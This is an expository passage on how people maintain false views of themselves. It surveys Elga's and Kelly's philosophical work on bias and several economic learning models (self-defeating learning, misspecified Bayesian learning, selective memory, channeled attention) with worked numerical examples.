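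People can also be incoherent. Elga (2003), in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, describes a friend, Daria, who agreed that studies had given her strong evidence against astrology and that she had no comparable evidence for it. She still believed in it as firmly as before because it made her happy. Daria believes that astrology is true and that her evidence is against it, not that astrology is both true and false, so she can accept the criticism of her evidence without changing her mind. Elga considers this less reasonable than the wishful thinking that probably led her to astrology, since she at least thought then that the evidence was on her side.

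### The errors that an agent can know about

The limit applies to specific errors that an agent is making now. The geologist can know that she was wrong last year. A man who foresees that he will judge badly after several drinks can plan for it by taking only a little money to the bar, because he is not making the error yet.

People can also know that some of their present beliefs are false without knowing which. In the preface to a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, Raymond Wilder apologised for its errors, although he presumably believed every statement in it. A reprint thirty years later contained three pages of corrections. D. C. Makinson turned this apology into the preface paradox. If rational people who believe two things must also believe both together, Wilder had to believe his whole book was true while also believing it was not. Many philosophers conclude that the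 rule about combining beliefs is wrong.

The apology makes sense if belief comes in degrees. Suppose an author makes 300 independent claims and is 99% sure of each. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she should be about 95% sure that the book contains an error, and she should expect three. Even if the claims weren't independent and one mistake could make many of them false, the expected number would still be three, so she could give at most a 2% chance to half or more of her claims being false.

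Her humility does not help her find the three errors, because she has already allowed for them by being 99% sure of each claim rather than certain. A person can sincerely admit to having faults for decades without correcting any of them. *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross, 2005) similarly reports that people admit to bias in the abstract more readily than in any specific instance. The logic justifies only part of this pattern. Someone who thinks that bias affects a fifth of her decisions should, on average, give a 20% chance that it affected each one. If she puts the chance close to zero for every decision, her estimates are inconsistent.

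A person can also know that they tend to err in a particular direction. Elga was convinced by research suggesting that most people overrate themselves, and he had no reason to think he was an exception. He compares himself to a pilot who learns that altimeters tend to read too high. Elga thinks people should lower their estimates of themselves, just as the pilot should lower his estimate of his altitude. If the altimeter reads 3,000 feet and the usual error is 200, the pilot's new estimate is 2,800. He can go on believing that the altimeter reads high because he no longer believes its reading.

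Elga considers three excuses for not making the correction:

- *The evidence is only statistical.* So is the pilot's, and he should still act on it.
- *People rate themselves highly because they choose standards that suit them.* A cautious driver values caution and a fast one values decisiveness. Elga accepts that this explains some of the findings, but not why people overestimate how quickly they will recover from an illness, where the standard is fixed.
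- *The subjects were not like me.* Many were undergraduates, but researchers have found the same tendency among managers and professors.

Although he rejected all three, Elga found that he lowered his opinion of himself only while thinking about the research in his office. The effect vanished as soon as he had to make dinner or write a paper. He describes himself as wavering between a reflective state, in which he makes the correction, and an ordinary state, in which he doesn't. If someone interrupted a lecture that he thought was going splendidly and reminded him of the research, he would admit that it was probably going less well. Unlike Daria, who notices the conflict and leaves it unresolved, Elga corrects his view every time he examines it. But he spends most of his life in the ordinary state, so his inflated view can last for years.

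### Why other people look more biased

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that similar constraints affect how people judge one another. He defines bias, in the sense that implies criticism, as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as the norm of judging accurately. To decide whether someone departs from a norm, we need a view of what it requires in that case, and we normally use our own.

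Suppose two teachers, Ann and Ben, mark the same essays, and Ben's marks are on average ten points higher. If Ann thinks her own marks are right, she is committed to thinking that Ben's are systematically too high, which makes him biased by Kelly's definition. She cannot think her own current marks are systematically off, because if she thought they were ten points too low, she would raise them. Ben can reason the same way about Ann. At least one of them is wrong, but each sees more bias in the other, even if neither is vain. Kelly uses his account to explain why people accused of bias so often reply that their accuser is the biased one.

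Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, offer a more psychological explanation, tracing the asymmetry partly to people's sense that they see the world as it is. Kelly's explanation would apply even to someone without that illusion. He also argues, in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, that it is not merely contingent that introspection is an unreliable test for bias. The case of the teachers suggests that one reason might be that when Ann checks her marks, she relies on the same sense of what an essay deserves that she used to give them.

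Kelly's argument covers only part of the tendency to see bias in others. It gives Ann a reason to find bias in people who disagree with her, but no reason to think herself less biased than colleagues who give the same marks as she does. It also does not apply to her marks from last year, which she can compare with other teachers' marks as a stranger would. Disagreement with Ben should make her less sure of her own marks unless she has reason to trust her judgment more than his.

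Bias also differs from error. Kelly argues in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that a person can know something in a biased way. Oliver could therefore admit that he is biased about immigration and still coherently insist that he is right. He would have a problem only if he also thought the bias had made him more confident than his evidence warranted, yet did not lower his confidence.

A reasonable person may also come to trust critics less because they disagree with him. Suppose Oliver thinks there is a 50% chance that Olivia is a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that she is no better than a coin toss. He is 80% sure of his view, and she tells him it is false. By Bayes' rule, his confidence in his view should fall to 63%, but his confidence that she is a good judge should also fall, to 34%. If he had started out 95% sure, he would end up 89% sure of his view and only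 22% sure that she is a good judge. Because he now trusts her less, her next criticism will lower his confidence less than it otherwise would, so his belief slightly sustains itself. If his view is false, her criticism still moves him toward the truth.

### What logic leaves unexplained

A false belief can still collapse quickly. The learner who started out 90% sure of being skilled, and gave each failure its proper weight, was only 25% sure after three failures. At the start they could give at most a 10% chance to being wrong, and at every later step they stayed within the limit set by their confidence at that point. They could change their mind by counting failures, which are facts a confident person can accept, without ever having to think "I am confident, and I am mistaken".

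Because people cannot start by recognizing a specific current error, something else has to prompt the correction, such as a bad result, a record of past judgments or another person's opinion. Without such prompts, even an unbiased person may stay wrong for a long time. If a false belief survives many of them, the explanation has to lie in how the person treats them.

Elga says that if he learned that people overestimate how long they spend in elevators, he would lower his own estimate at once, and he doubts that he would have any choice. The reasoning and the kind of evidence are the same as for his abilities, yet only the elevator estimate would stay corrected. He is reporting his own experience, not an experiment. The obvious difference is that he wants to be a good lecturer, while hardly anyone cares how long they spend in elevators. But it is also much easier to time an elevator ride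 than to measure how good a lecture was, which would matter even to someone with no vanity.

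## A model of learning that protects a false self-view

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) presents a mathematical model of how people who overrate themselves learn about everything else. Under some conditions, they become more and more wrong about the world and end up with results that give them no reason to doubt themselves. For example, a lecturer who is certain of his own skill will blame the audience when a lecture falls flat, though he may be at fault. If he decides the audience is slow and simplifies his next lecture, he may bore them, and their boredom will seem to confirm his opinion of them.

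### One mistake and its consequences

In the model, an agent performs the same task again and again. Her output each time depends on her action, her ability, an outside factor that she cannot observe, and luck:

output = Q(action, ability, factor) + luck

Q rises with ability and with the factor. The best action also rises with the factor. For example, the action might be how much freedom a manager gives her team, and the factor might be how capable the team is. A more capable team works best with more freedom. Ability and the factor never change, and luck averages out to zero. The agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate the factor from her actions and their results, then chooses the action she expects to give the highest output.

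The person in this model makes only one mistake. She is certain that her ability is higher than it is. Her certainty amounts to infinite odds, so no result can change her mind about it. When output disappoints her, she therefore concludes that her team is less able than she thought. She misattributes the result without looking for an excuse, because a weaker team is the best explanation given what she believes about herself.

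The damage begins when she acts on this conclusion. She gives the team less freedom, the team does worse, and she lowers her opinion of it again. Heidhues and colleagues call this self-defeating learning, and they give examples that illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. They compare it to the "set-up-to-fail syndrome" that Manzoni and Barsoux described in workplaces, where a manager responds to a subordinate's poor performance with closer control and duller tasks, which reduce the subordinate's motivation. They also suggest that a man who overrates his appeal may decide that his partner is not very nice, treat her more aggressively, and get even less respect from her.

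### A worked case

Suppose that output follows a simple formula:

output = ability + factor − 0.8 × (distance between action and factor)

The manager's true ability is 5, but she is certain that it is 6. The team's true capability is 10. She does best when the team's freedom matches its capability, so she sets the freedom equal to her estimate of that capability. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out luck and let her infer the team's capability from her latest result alone, although in the full model she uses all her results.

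She starts with the correct estimate of the team's capability, 10, and gives the team the right amount of freedom. She expects an output of 6 + 10 = 16 but gets 5 + 10 = 15. If the team's capability were x, she would expect a freedom of 10 to produce 6 + x − 0.8 × (10 − x), which equals 15 when x is 9.44. She therefore decides that the team is a little weaker than she thought and that she gave it a little too much freedom.

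She reduces its freedom to 9.44. This is 0.56 too low and reduces output by 0.44, to 14.56. She expected 15.44, so she lowers her estimate again, to 8.95.

| Attempt | Freedom she gives | Output she expects | Output she gets | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 9.44 |
| 2 | 9.44 | 15.44 | 14.56 | 8.95 |
| 3 | 8.95 | 14.95 | 14.16 | 8.51 |
| 11 | 6.54 | 12.54 | 12.23 | 6.37 |
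| 21 | 5.47 | 11.47 | 11.38 | 5.42 |
| Long run | 5 | 11 | 11 | 5 |

Her disappointments get smaller because her expectations fall faster than her output. Each time her estimate drops by 1, she expects 1 less, but her output falls by only 0.8. The estimate settles at 5, half the true value. She then produces exactly the 11 she expects, although she could have produced 15.

The size of her final error follows from the formula. Compared with the 15 that she could have had, she expects 1 more because she overrates herself, and less by the amount of her error about the team. She actually gets less by 0.8 times that error. Expectation and result agree when 1 − error = −0.8 × error, which gives:

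error = overconfidence / (1 − 0.8) = 1 / 0.2 = 5

Because she overrated herself by 1 point, she came to underrate the team by 5 points and lost 4 points of output. If company rules had fixed the team's freedom at 10, her estimate would have stopped at 9.44 and output would have stayed at 15. Heidhues and colleagues prove more generally that agents who start at or above the best action end up more wrong about the outside factor when they can adjust their action than when they cannot.

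### Why underconfidence does less damage

Now suppose that the manager underrates herself by the same amount and is certain that her ability is 4. She again starts with the correct estimate of the team. She expects an output of 14 and gets 15, so by the same method as before, she raises her estimate of the team to 15 and gives it far too much freedom. She then expects 19, but output drops to 11. She lowers her estimate to 10.56, and at that setting she expects 14.56 and gets it.

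error = underconfidence / (1 + 0.8) = 1 / 1.8 = 0.56

The difference arises because choosing the wrong action always lowers output. An overconfident person explains results that are worse than she expected, so when acting on her explanation lowers output further, the drop looks like more support for it. When an underconfident person acts on her explanation, the drop counts against it, because she was explaining results that were better than she expected.

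The table shows what happens when the penalty for a wrong action is larger or smaller than 0.8.

| Penalty | Error if overconfident by 1 | Final output | Error if underconfident by 1 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 0.67 | 14.67 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 0.56 | 14.56 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 0.53 | 14.53 |

The more it matters to choose the right action, the further the overconfident manager ends up from it. When the penalty for a wrong action is larger, her misjudgment reduces output more, and she has to think even less of the team to explain the result. Heidhues and colleagues show that for output functions of this kind, an overconfident agent's lasting loss can be any multiple of her overconfidence, while an underconfident agent always loses less than the amount by which she underrates herself.

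The model limits the underconfident manager's error about the team, but she is still certain, wrongly, that her ability is 4.

### Stable beliefs and Berk–Nash equilibrium

Heidhues and colleagues call the manager's final estimate a stable belief. When she does what seems best given that belief, she gets, on average, what she expects. With any other estimate, her results would on average be better or worse than she expected, and evidence against the estimate would accumulate. For example, if the overconfident manager had started with an estimate of 3, she would have expected 9, got 9.4 and moved her estimate up toward 5.

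Luck makes individual results misleading, but Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the agent's estimate still converges to the stable belief with probability 1. In their proof, an overconfident agent eventually rules out every value of the factor above the true one. This limits the actions she will take and therefore the results she can get, which lets her rule out more values, until only one is left. In a special case, they prove the same for an agent who plans ahead and may try an action only to learn from it.

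The idea of a stable belief comes from Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, who introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016. It describes people who consider a range of theories about the world that does not include the true one. The manager is such a person, since she considers many values for the team's capability but only one for her own ability. Ghosh (2025) explains in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* that in equilibrium, people do what is best according to the theory they have settled on, and that theory fits the results of what they do at least as well as any other they consider. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this fit by how far a theory's probabilities are from the true ones.

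The first half of the name refers to a 1966 result by the statistician Robert Berk. He proved that Bayesian learners who consider only false theories come to believe whichever one is closest to the truth. Berk's learners only observe, but when learners also act, their theory affects which evidence they see. It may fit that evidence well only because they used it to choose their actions.

The manager's low opinion of her team sustains itself in this way because it makes her withhold the freedom that would have shown her what the team could do. Her high opinion of herself survives more simply, because the model assumes she is certain of it. But her self-view also shapes her opinion of the team, which leads her to a point where her results no longer contradict that self-view.

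### Whether her results could expose the mistake

Heidhues and colleagues ask whether an agent could discover her mistake by looking back over infinitely many results. From each result, she subtracts the output her final belief predicts for the action she took, and the remainder should be luck. In the model she knows how often luck of each size should occur, so she can check whether the remainders follow that pattern. She may use all her results or any selection she chose in advance. In the long run the remainders match the expected pattern perfectly, and she finds nothing wrong. The economists consider this a much stricter check than people would realistically apply to their own views.

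The worked case shows why the check does not reveal the manager's error. When she gives the team a freedom of 5, the true account (ability 5, capability 10) predicts an output of 5 + 10 − 4 = 11. Her account (ability 6, capability 5) predicts 6 + 5 = 11. New results at this setting therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and favour neither account. If she had no other evidence, she would fall outside the narrow definition of self-deception, as Betty the campaign worker did, even if her belief came from vanity.

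But she passes the check only because she has stopped varying her action. If she sometimes gave the team a freedom of 6, she would expect 10.2, because she thinks that 6 is too much, but she would get 11.8. If her ability is 6, no estimate of the team can explain both 11 at the lower setting and 11.8 at the higher one. Heidhues and colleagues show more generally that an agent who had to keep using two different actions would fail the check. They leave open whether she would also fail a more sophisticated test based on how quickly her beliefs settle.

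Her earliest results could also have exposed the mistake. She got 15 with a freedom of 10 and 14.56 with a freedom of 9.44. Comparing these results using the formula would show that her ability is at most 5. In the worked case, she uses only her latest result, so she never compares them. A person who had forgotten the earlier result couldn't compare them either. In the full model, she keeps all her results, but luck makes the comparison less clear, and she is so certain about her ability that she rules out the answer.

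People may also be less inclined to check when things go as they expect. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) models agents who fear that all their theories are wrong but worry less when a theory has explained their past results well. By this rule, the manager would worry most during her early disappointments and less as her predictions became accurate.

### Harmless mistakes and giving up too soon

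Misattribution does not always lead to bad decisions. Suppose the manager chooses only her own effort, and output depends on that effort and on everyone's total ability. Her true ability is 5 and the others' is 10, for a total of 15. She believes hers is 6 and theirs is 9. Because her total is still correct, she works exactly as hard as she should, even though she gives herself too much credit.

Heidhues and colleagues prove that people with false views of their ability always learn to act optimally if, and in a certain sense only if, ability and the outside factor affect output through a single combined quantity of this kind. The manager's data then cannot separate the two causes. This protects her from the consequences of her mistake, though statisticians usually see it as an obstacle. It also means that she could vary her effort for ever without discovering the mistake.

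Self-defeating learning occurs when the best action depends much less on ability than on the outside factor, or depends on the two in opposite ways. Delegation is an example of the second case, because people should delegate less if they are good at the job themselves and more if their colleague is. When the best action rises with both ability and the outside factor, an overconfident person starts by doing too much. Her growing pessimism about the outside factor at first brings her closer to the right action, but may then take her past it.

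Misattribution can also make overconfident people give up. Suppose the manager could move to another job where she would produce 13. If she judged her ability correctly, she would stay, because she can produce 15 in her current job. Because she is overconfident, she at first expects to produce 16 and stays, but after eight results her expectation has fallen below 13 and she leaves.

In her next job she may meet a new outside factor to learn about and to blame. Heidhues and colleagues suggest this could help overconfidence last, because people who often change tasks keep learning about new circumstances and learn little about themselves. They had no direct evidence that overconfident people change tasks too often, though they note that researchers have linked overconfidence in chief executives to mergers and innovation, both of which involve new directions.

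### Where the inflated self-view comes from

An obvious objection is that the model assumes what needs explaining, since the manager is certain of her ability from the start and no experience can change her mind. Heidhues and colleagues reply that many psychologists think people are extremely reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. They add that if people eventually learned to judge themselves correctly, overconfidence would be less common among those who have had plenty of opportunity to learn.

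They also offer a variant in which the agent starts out unsure of her ability. She observes her output correctly and also gets a noisy measure of her relative contribution, which is her own part in the output minus everything else. She unknowingly sees this second measure with a flattering bias. To support this assumption, the economists cite a 1979 study by Ross and Sicoly, who asked married couples what share of various household chores each of them did. The two answers typically added up to more than 100%.

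In the worked case, output is the manager's ability plus everything else, and her relative contribution is her ability minus everything else. Adding the two cancels everything else, and halving the sum gives her ability. With the team's freedom at 10, output is 15 and her relative contribution is 5 − 10 = −5, so her ability is (15 − 5) / 2 = 5. If her bias makes her see −3 instead of −5, she gets (15 − 3) / 2 = 6. More experience averages out luck but not the bias, so she becomes sure that her ability is 6. Her estimate of the team then settles at 5, as before.

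The variant answers only part of the objection, because it replaces a fixed belief with a fixed blind spot and leaves unexplained why she never discovers that blind spot. A fixed bias, like a fixed discount on failures, makes her inflated view of herself last but doesn't make it self-sustaining.

### Agents who can change their minds about themselves

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) relaxes the assumption of certainty in a different way. The agent acts on one theory at a time but also considers a rival. In a version of the team problem, her current theory might be that her ability is 6, and the rival that it is 5. Neither theory fixes the teammate's ability. After each result, she compares how probable all the results so far are under the two theories. If they are, say, ten times as probable under the rival, she switches to it, and she may later switch back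 by the same rule.

In Ba's sense, a theory persists against a rival if there is some chance that the agent will eventually adopt the theory for good. It is globally robust if it persists against every possible rival, including the truth. For a false theory to be globally robust, it must lead to actions whose results it predicts perfectly, and the agent must have some chance of sticking to those actions. The first condition is stricter than Berk–Nash equilibrium, where the theory only has to fit as well as any other that the agent considers.

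Ba finds that in the team problem any degree of overconfidence can meet these requirements, and so can mild underconfidence. Stronger underconfidence meets them at some levels but not at others. This pattern appears because Ba's agent can choose only from a limited set of effort levels. We can reproduce it in the worked case by letting the manager set the team's freedom only at whole numbers:

- If she believes that her ability is 6, she settles at a freedom of 9. Her output is 14.2, which a team capability of 8.56 would explain exactly. Her estimate stops falling this early because she cannot make small adjustments.
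- If she believes that her ability is 4.4, she never settles. A freedom of 10 gives an output of 15, which suggests a capability of 13. But a freedom of 13 gives 12.6, which suggests a capability of 10.33 and sends her back to 10. No single capability explains both results unless she changes her view of herself. The rival theory that her ability is 5 explains both, so she will eventually switch to it.
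- If she believes that her ability is 4, she settles at 11 and has no reason to switch.

Some levels of underconfidence are therefore unstable, but these are not simply the largest ones. Ba (2025) proves in *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* that, for any discrete set of actions, the unstable levels together cover more than some positive range. Ba (2021) suggests in another version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, that underconfidence needs less intervention than overconfidence because it corrects itself.

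This is weaker evidence for lasting overconfidence than it may seem. Ba shows that an overconfident theory has some chance, possibly a small one, of surviving for ever. The agent must also start with fairly entrenched beliefs. If she switches only when the rival is ten times as probable, she must start with more than a tenth of her confidence on values of the outside factor that fit her final results. The original manager initially thought her team's capability was 10, so she might well have switched during the long run of disappointments before her estimate came near 5. But switching more readily does not always bring agents closer to the truth, because a run of bad luck can then lead them to abandon a correct theory.

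Pessimism sometimes lasts longer than optimism. Ba also describes investors who misjudge the state of the market. Extreme pessimists put all their money in a safe asset, so they never see what the risky assets would have paid and never learn that they were wrong. Extreme optimists do learn this, because they buy the risky assets and see the returns.

### A rival account without a false starting point

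Underconfident people may likewise avoid the evidence that would correct them. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, describes an agent who starts with an accurate estimate of her ability, is not certain of it, and revises it by Bayes' rule. She has no team to blame, so she has to divide the credit for each result between her ability and luck:

output = effort × ability + luck

Effort achieves more for able people, so a person tries harder when she thinks she is able. If luck affects her results equally however hard she tries, she learns more about her ability from a result when she has worked hard for it.

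Suppose two people both have a true ability of 2, but because of luck, one estimates hers at 3 and the other at 1. Each estimate has a variance of 1, and the variance of luck is 4. Each person puts in effort equal to her estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the first person then moves her estimate 69% of the way toward the ability that her next result indicates, while the second moves hers only 20% of the way. If both results indicate the true ability, their estimates become 2.31 and 1.20. Their average estimate was correct before, but it has now fallen to 1.75.

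The bias goes the other way if people believe that trying harder exposes them so much more to chance that the variance they attribute to luck grows faster than the square of their effort. They then learn little from results they worked hard for, so those who overestimate themselves are slow to find out, and the average estimate is too high. Lemoine shows that the bias depends on what people believe about effort and chance, whether or not they are right.

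In one of his examples, which he simulated a million times, the agents' average estimate is too low, and the error is largest in the second period. It is still 40% of that maximum in the tenth period, but 4% in the hundredth and 0.8% in the five-hundredth. The error lasts a long time, but with endless experience it would disappear.

None of these people are deceiving themselves. They have no motive for their errors, they give each result its proper weight, and they do not expect their estimates to drift in either direction. Only an observer who knows their true ability can see that their estimates are too low on average. That observer could easily mistake them for people who refuse to face the facts, because a group that misjudges itself year after year looks much the same from outside whether or not it is deceiving itself.

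Lemoine relates his model to depression, in which people who doubt themselves may withdraw and so get little evidence that they are wrong. He thinks cognitive behavioural therapy helps because it gets them active again and changes how they interpret what happens to them. He contrasts his model, which does not require agents to start out overconfident, with one by Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, whose agent is unsure of both her ability and her surroundings. If she starts out overconfident, she credits good results to herself and blames bad ones on her surroundings, and her overconfidence can last for quite a while.

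In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, the overconfident manager becomes more wrong about her team as results accumulate and learns nothing about herself, while Lemoine's agents slowly come to judge themselves correctly. In both models, though, the errors arise partly because people choose their own actions. The manager's estimate of her team would have stopped at 9.44 if she could not have changed how much freedom it had, and the average bias in Lemoine's model disappears if people commit to a level of effort in advance. Experimenters can test this by fixing what people do. They can also remove the outside factor to see how people respond to bad results when they have nothing else to blame.

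## Models of selective memory and attention

The overconfident manager remembers her results and blames them on her team. People can also keep a false view of themselves by forgetting the results that count against it, or by never paying attention to them. Economists have modelled both possibilities, and only some of their models require the person to want the false view.

### Why someone might hide bad news from herself

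Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), start from the problem of procrastination. In March, a student plans to do a demanding project in May if it turns out to be worth the effort. When May comes, the effort is immediate and the reward is still distant, so she gives the reward less weight relative to the effort than she did in March. She is more likely to do the work if she thinks she is good at it, so in March she has a reason to keep her future opinion of herself high.

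Suppose the project is worth 100 to her if it succeeds, and in May she counts the reward at only 75% of its value. If her chance of success is 40%, then in March she wants to do the project if the effort costs less than 40. But if she still knows in May that her chance is 40%, she will do it only if the cost is below 30. If the cost turns out to be 35, she will put off work that she had rightly thought worth doing. If she had forgotten the bad mark from which she learned that her chance was 40%, she might have done it.

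She can make herself less likely to have the mark in mind in May by throwing away the marked paper, avoiding people who would remind her of it, going over old praise, or looking for reasons to think the examiner was incompetent. Bénabou and Tirole do not assume that she can delete a memory at will.

The economists also mention two other motives for hiding bad news: it is pleasant to think well of oneself, and people who believe in their own abilities find it easier to convince others. Their account of memory works with any of the three motives, but the motives lead to different behaviour when a student only needs a pass. If she thinks she is very able, she may stop working, so a student who wants to keep herself working would play down her good marks. One who wants to feel good about herself would normally have no reason to.

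### How far to trust a clean memory

In May, the student may remember no bad marks. Perhaps she never had any, or perhaps she has forgotten them. If q is the share of people who had no bad news, and λ is the probability that someone who had bad news remembers it, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that a clean memory is genuine = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

In a group of 100 people with q = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, 50 had no bad news. Of the other 50, 10 remember their bad news and 40 have forgotten it. Ninety people therefore remember no bad news, and 50 of them, about 56%, had none. Someone among the 90 who is unaware of their own forgetting would put the chance that they had none at 100%. Someone who allows for only half of the forgetting would put it at 71%.

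People who know they forget bad news can still misjudge themselves. Suppose ninety people remember no bad news, but forty of them received some and forgot it. Those forty have a 40% chance of success, and the other fifty have an 80% chance. If all ninety know how often people forget, each will estimate a 62% chance. The forty then overrate themselves by 22 points and the fifty underrate themselves by 18, so the errors cancel out across the group. If they were all unaware of their forgetting, each would estimate 80%, and there would be no underestimates to offset the forty overestimates.

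Most people can overrate themselves even when the errors cancel out. If only 30 of the 100 people had no bad news, 56 of the other 70 would forget theirs, so 86 would remember none. Those 86 would estimate their chance at 54%, which is above the true average of 52%. So the 94% of professors who rate themselves above their average colleague are not necessarily reasoning badly.

One forgotten mark cannot explain a view that lasts for years, so this example uses a longer record. As before, skilled people succeed 80% of the time and unskilled people 40%. An unskilled woman is initially 50% confident that she is skilled, and she makes ten attempts. She remembers all her successes but only one failure in five, so she will probably remember about four successes and one failure. If she thinks her memory is complete, she ends up 84% confident that she is skilled. If she knows how much she forgets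 but cannot recall how many attempts she made, she ends up 33% confident. With more attempts, she would tend toward certainty that she is skilled in the first case and toward the truth in the second. Her memory is equally selective in both cases, so the inflated view survives because she does not know that she forgets more failures than successes.

Bénabou and Tirole doubt that many people are completely unaware of such forgetting. Someone who does it regularly will probably notice, or hear about it from others. They quote Charles Darwin, who found that he forgot facts that conflicted with his results more easily than favourable ones, and so wrote the unfavourable ones down at once. But he did this because he had noticed the problem. A person who thinks her memory is fair has no reason to do the same, and the model does not explain why she would go on thinking so.

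### Honesty and denial as lasting habits

Even a student who knows that she tends to forget bad marks can settle into a habit of denial. Suppose half of all students get a bad mark, forgetting costs nothing, and the cost of the project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If she hides a bad mark from herself, she gains when the cost is between 30 and 40, because she does worthwhile work that she would otherwise have put off. She loses when her confidence makes her accept a cost above 40. How often she accepts such a cost depends on how much she trusts her memory when she recalls no bad mark.

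| How often she remembers bad marks | Her estimated chance of success with a clean memory | Highest cost she accepts | Average gain from hiding a bad mark | Average loss from hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 45 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Half the time | 67% | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always | 80% | 60 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A student who never remembers bad marks puts little trust in a memory with no bad marks in it. Hiding another one from herself will not make her very overconfident, so she is better off hiding it. A student who always remembers bad marks trusts such a memory completely. If she hid even one, she would take on far too much, so she is better off remembering it. Two students with the same ability and willpower can therefore have opposite habits, and neither has a reason to change. A student who remembers half her bad marks also has no reason to change, but if she began to remember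 slightly more or slightly fewer, she would benefit from going further in the same direction.

Bénabou and Tirole show that denial and honesty can both be stable habits only when willpower is moderate. In this example, only denial is stable if the student counts future rewards at less than 67% of their value, and only honesty is stable if she counts them at more than 80%.

Denial can persist even when it makes a person worse off. In the example, a student in denial who never had a bad mark cannot be sure she never had one, so she turns down projects that cost between 45 and 60, although her real chance of success is 80%. She loses about 4.1 on average as a result, while a student who did have a bad mark gains less than 0.4 by hiding it. Any student would prefer to be honest before knowing her mark, but once a student in denial gets a bad mark, she gains by hiding it. A friend who insists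 on talking about the mark could help her break the habit. Bénabou and Tirole find that denial can leave people better off on average if they rarely face costs high enough to discourage an able person who doubts herself.

The student in denial has an accurate view on average, since 60% is the true average chance of success. Her habit of denial sustains itself. Confidence can also help to sustain itself, because people may avoid learning about their ability in the first place. Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person would rather not learn about her ability in order to protect her motivation, so would anyone who starts out more confident, because they have more to lose. The result ignores any effort or expense involved in avoiding the information, and it uses a fairly strict definition of "more confident". People whose confidence is already too low for them to get to work instead look for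 feedback that might restore it.

### Evidence that seems irrelevant

People can also miss evidence they have no wish to avoid. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) point out that people use their beliefs to decide which facts are worth noticing. If those beliefs are false, people may ignore exactly the facts that would correct them.

Their main example is a patient who often takes medicine for a cold. She does not know how often she gets better quickly with the medicine, but she is certain that she rarely does without it. She therefore keeps track of the colds she treats and pays no attention to how long the others last. Suppose half of her colds clear up quickly whether she treats them or not, but she is certain that only 10% of untreated ones do. She correctly learns that half of her treated colds clear up quickly, and concludes that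 the medicine raises her chances of a quick recovery by 40 percentage points, when it does nothing. If a quick recovery is worth $50 to her and the medicine costs $10, she thinks she gains an average of $10 each time she takes it, but she loses $10.

Unlike the pessimistic investors in Ba's model, who never see the returns that would correct them, this patient could easily discover her error. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that she can see what happens without the medicine, for instance by watching an acquaintance who makes the opposite choice each time. In ten untreated colds, she would expect one quick recovery and would probably see about five. If her belief were true, five or more would occur in only about one in 600 sets of ten colds. But she never counts the quick recoveries, because she thinks she already knows how common they are. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call an error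 like hers attentionally stable, meaning that the facts she notices never become overwhelmingly more likely on the true account than on her own.

People can make the same mistake about themselves. In another example, Addy and Biddy both believe that Addy is 90% productive for half of his working hours and 10% productive for the rest. Addy is sure that his good hours are in the afternoon. Biddy is thinking of working with him, so she watches him to see whether his good hours match hers. She finds that his better hours are in the afternoon, but that he finishes only 20% of his tasks even then. Addy has seen at least as much of his own work, but he wasn't trying to answer a question that would have made him keep count. Kelly's account of why people see more bias in others requires them to disagree, but Biddy began with the same opinion of Addy's productivity as he did. She found the mistake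 because she knew less about his schedule.

Nobody in these examples needs a motive for the false belief, so Addy is not self-deceived unless a wish first made him sure of himself. Even then, the wish could later disappear and he would still have no reason to check.

Some experiments support parts of this account. In one that Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite, many experienced radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, even when they looked straight at it. People can clearly miss a lot while looking for something else, but the patient has to miss a pattern that builds up over years. An experiment by Esponda and colleagues is closer to the patient's situation because participants made the same kind of prediction many times and could see the results. Those who already knew some of the figures behind the problem were less likely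 to correct a common mistake than those who had to learn the figures from the results.

### Errors that inattention does not protect

The patient's mistake lasts because she is certain how often her untreated colds clear up quickly. If she were unsure whether the figure was an eighth or a quarter, and the difference affected whether she should buy the medicine, she would have a reason to count. She would then discover that the true figure was a half.

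A worker who is certain that he always submits his travel receipts promptly has no reason to check whether he has. A worker who knows he sometimes forgets, but underestimates how often, may put the task on a list and be surprised to find it still there a year later.

People also tend to discover that they are wrong if they keep looking for something that never happens. A man who thinks he has a miracle cure for baldness will eventually notice that his hair has not grown back. A useless cold remedy is harder to recognize because colds go away anyway. Someone who imagines a distinction that does not exist can also discover his mistake. If he suspects that a useless oil works better for some people than for others, he may compare their results and find that it works for nobody. Someone who overlooks a real distinction makes no such comparison, so he is less likely to notice his mistake.

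Higher stakes do not necessarily help. A person attends to facts according to how useful she thinks they are, so she may ignore even very valuable ones. Keeping better records does not help either if she sees no reason to read them. A patient who often forgets her pills can record every dose in a diary and still not realise how many she misses until a doctor makes her review it.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that real people cannot ignore everything they consider irrelevant. Even people who had never heard of nuclear weapons would notice a mushroom cloud. Their account is more plausible for errors that show up only as a pattern across many unremarkable events. A lecturer's exaggerated opinion of his lectures might be one such error.

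### When a favourable self-view collapses

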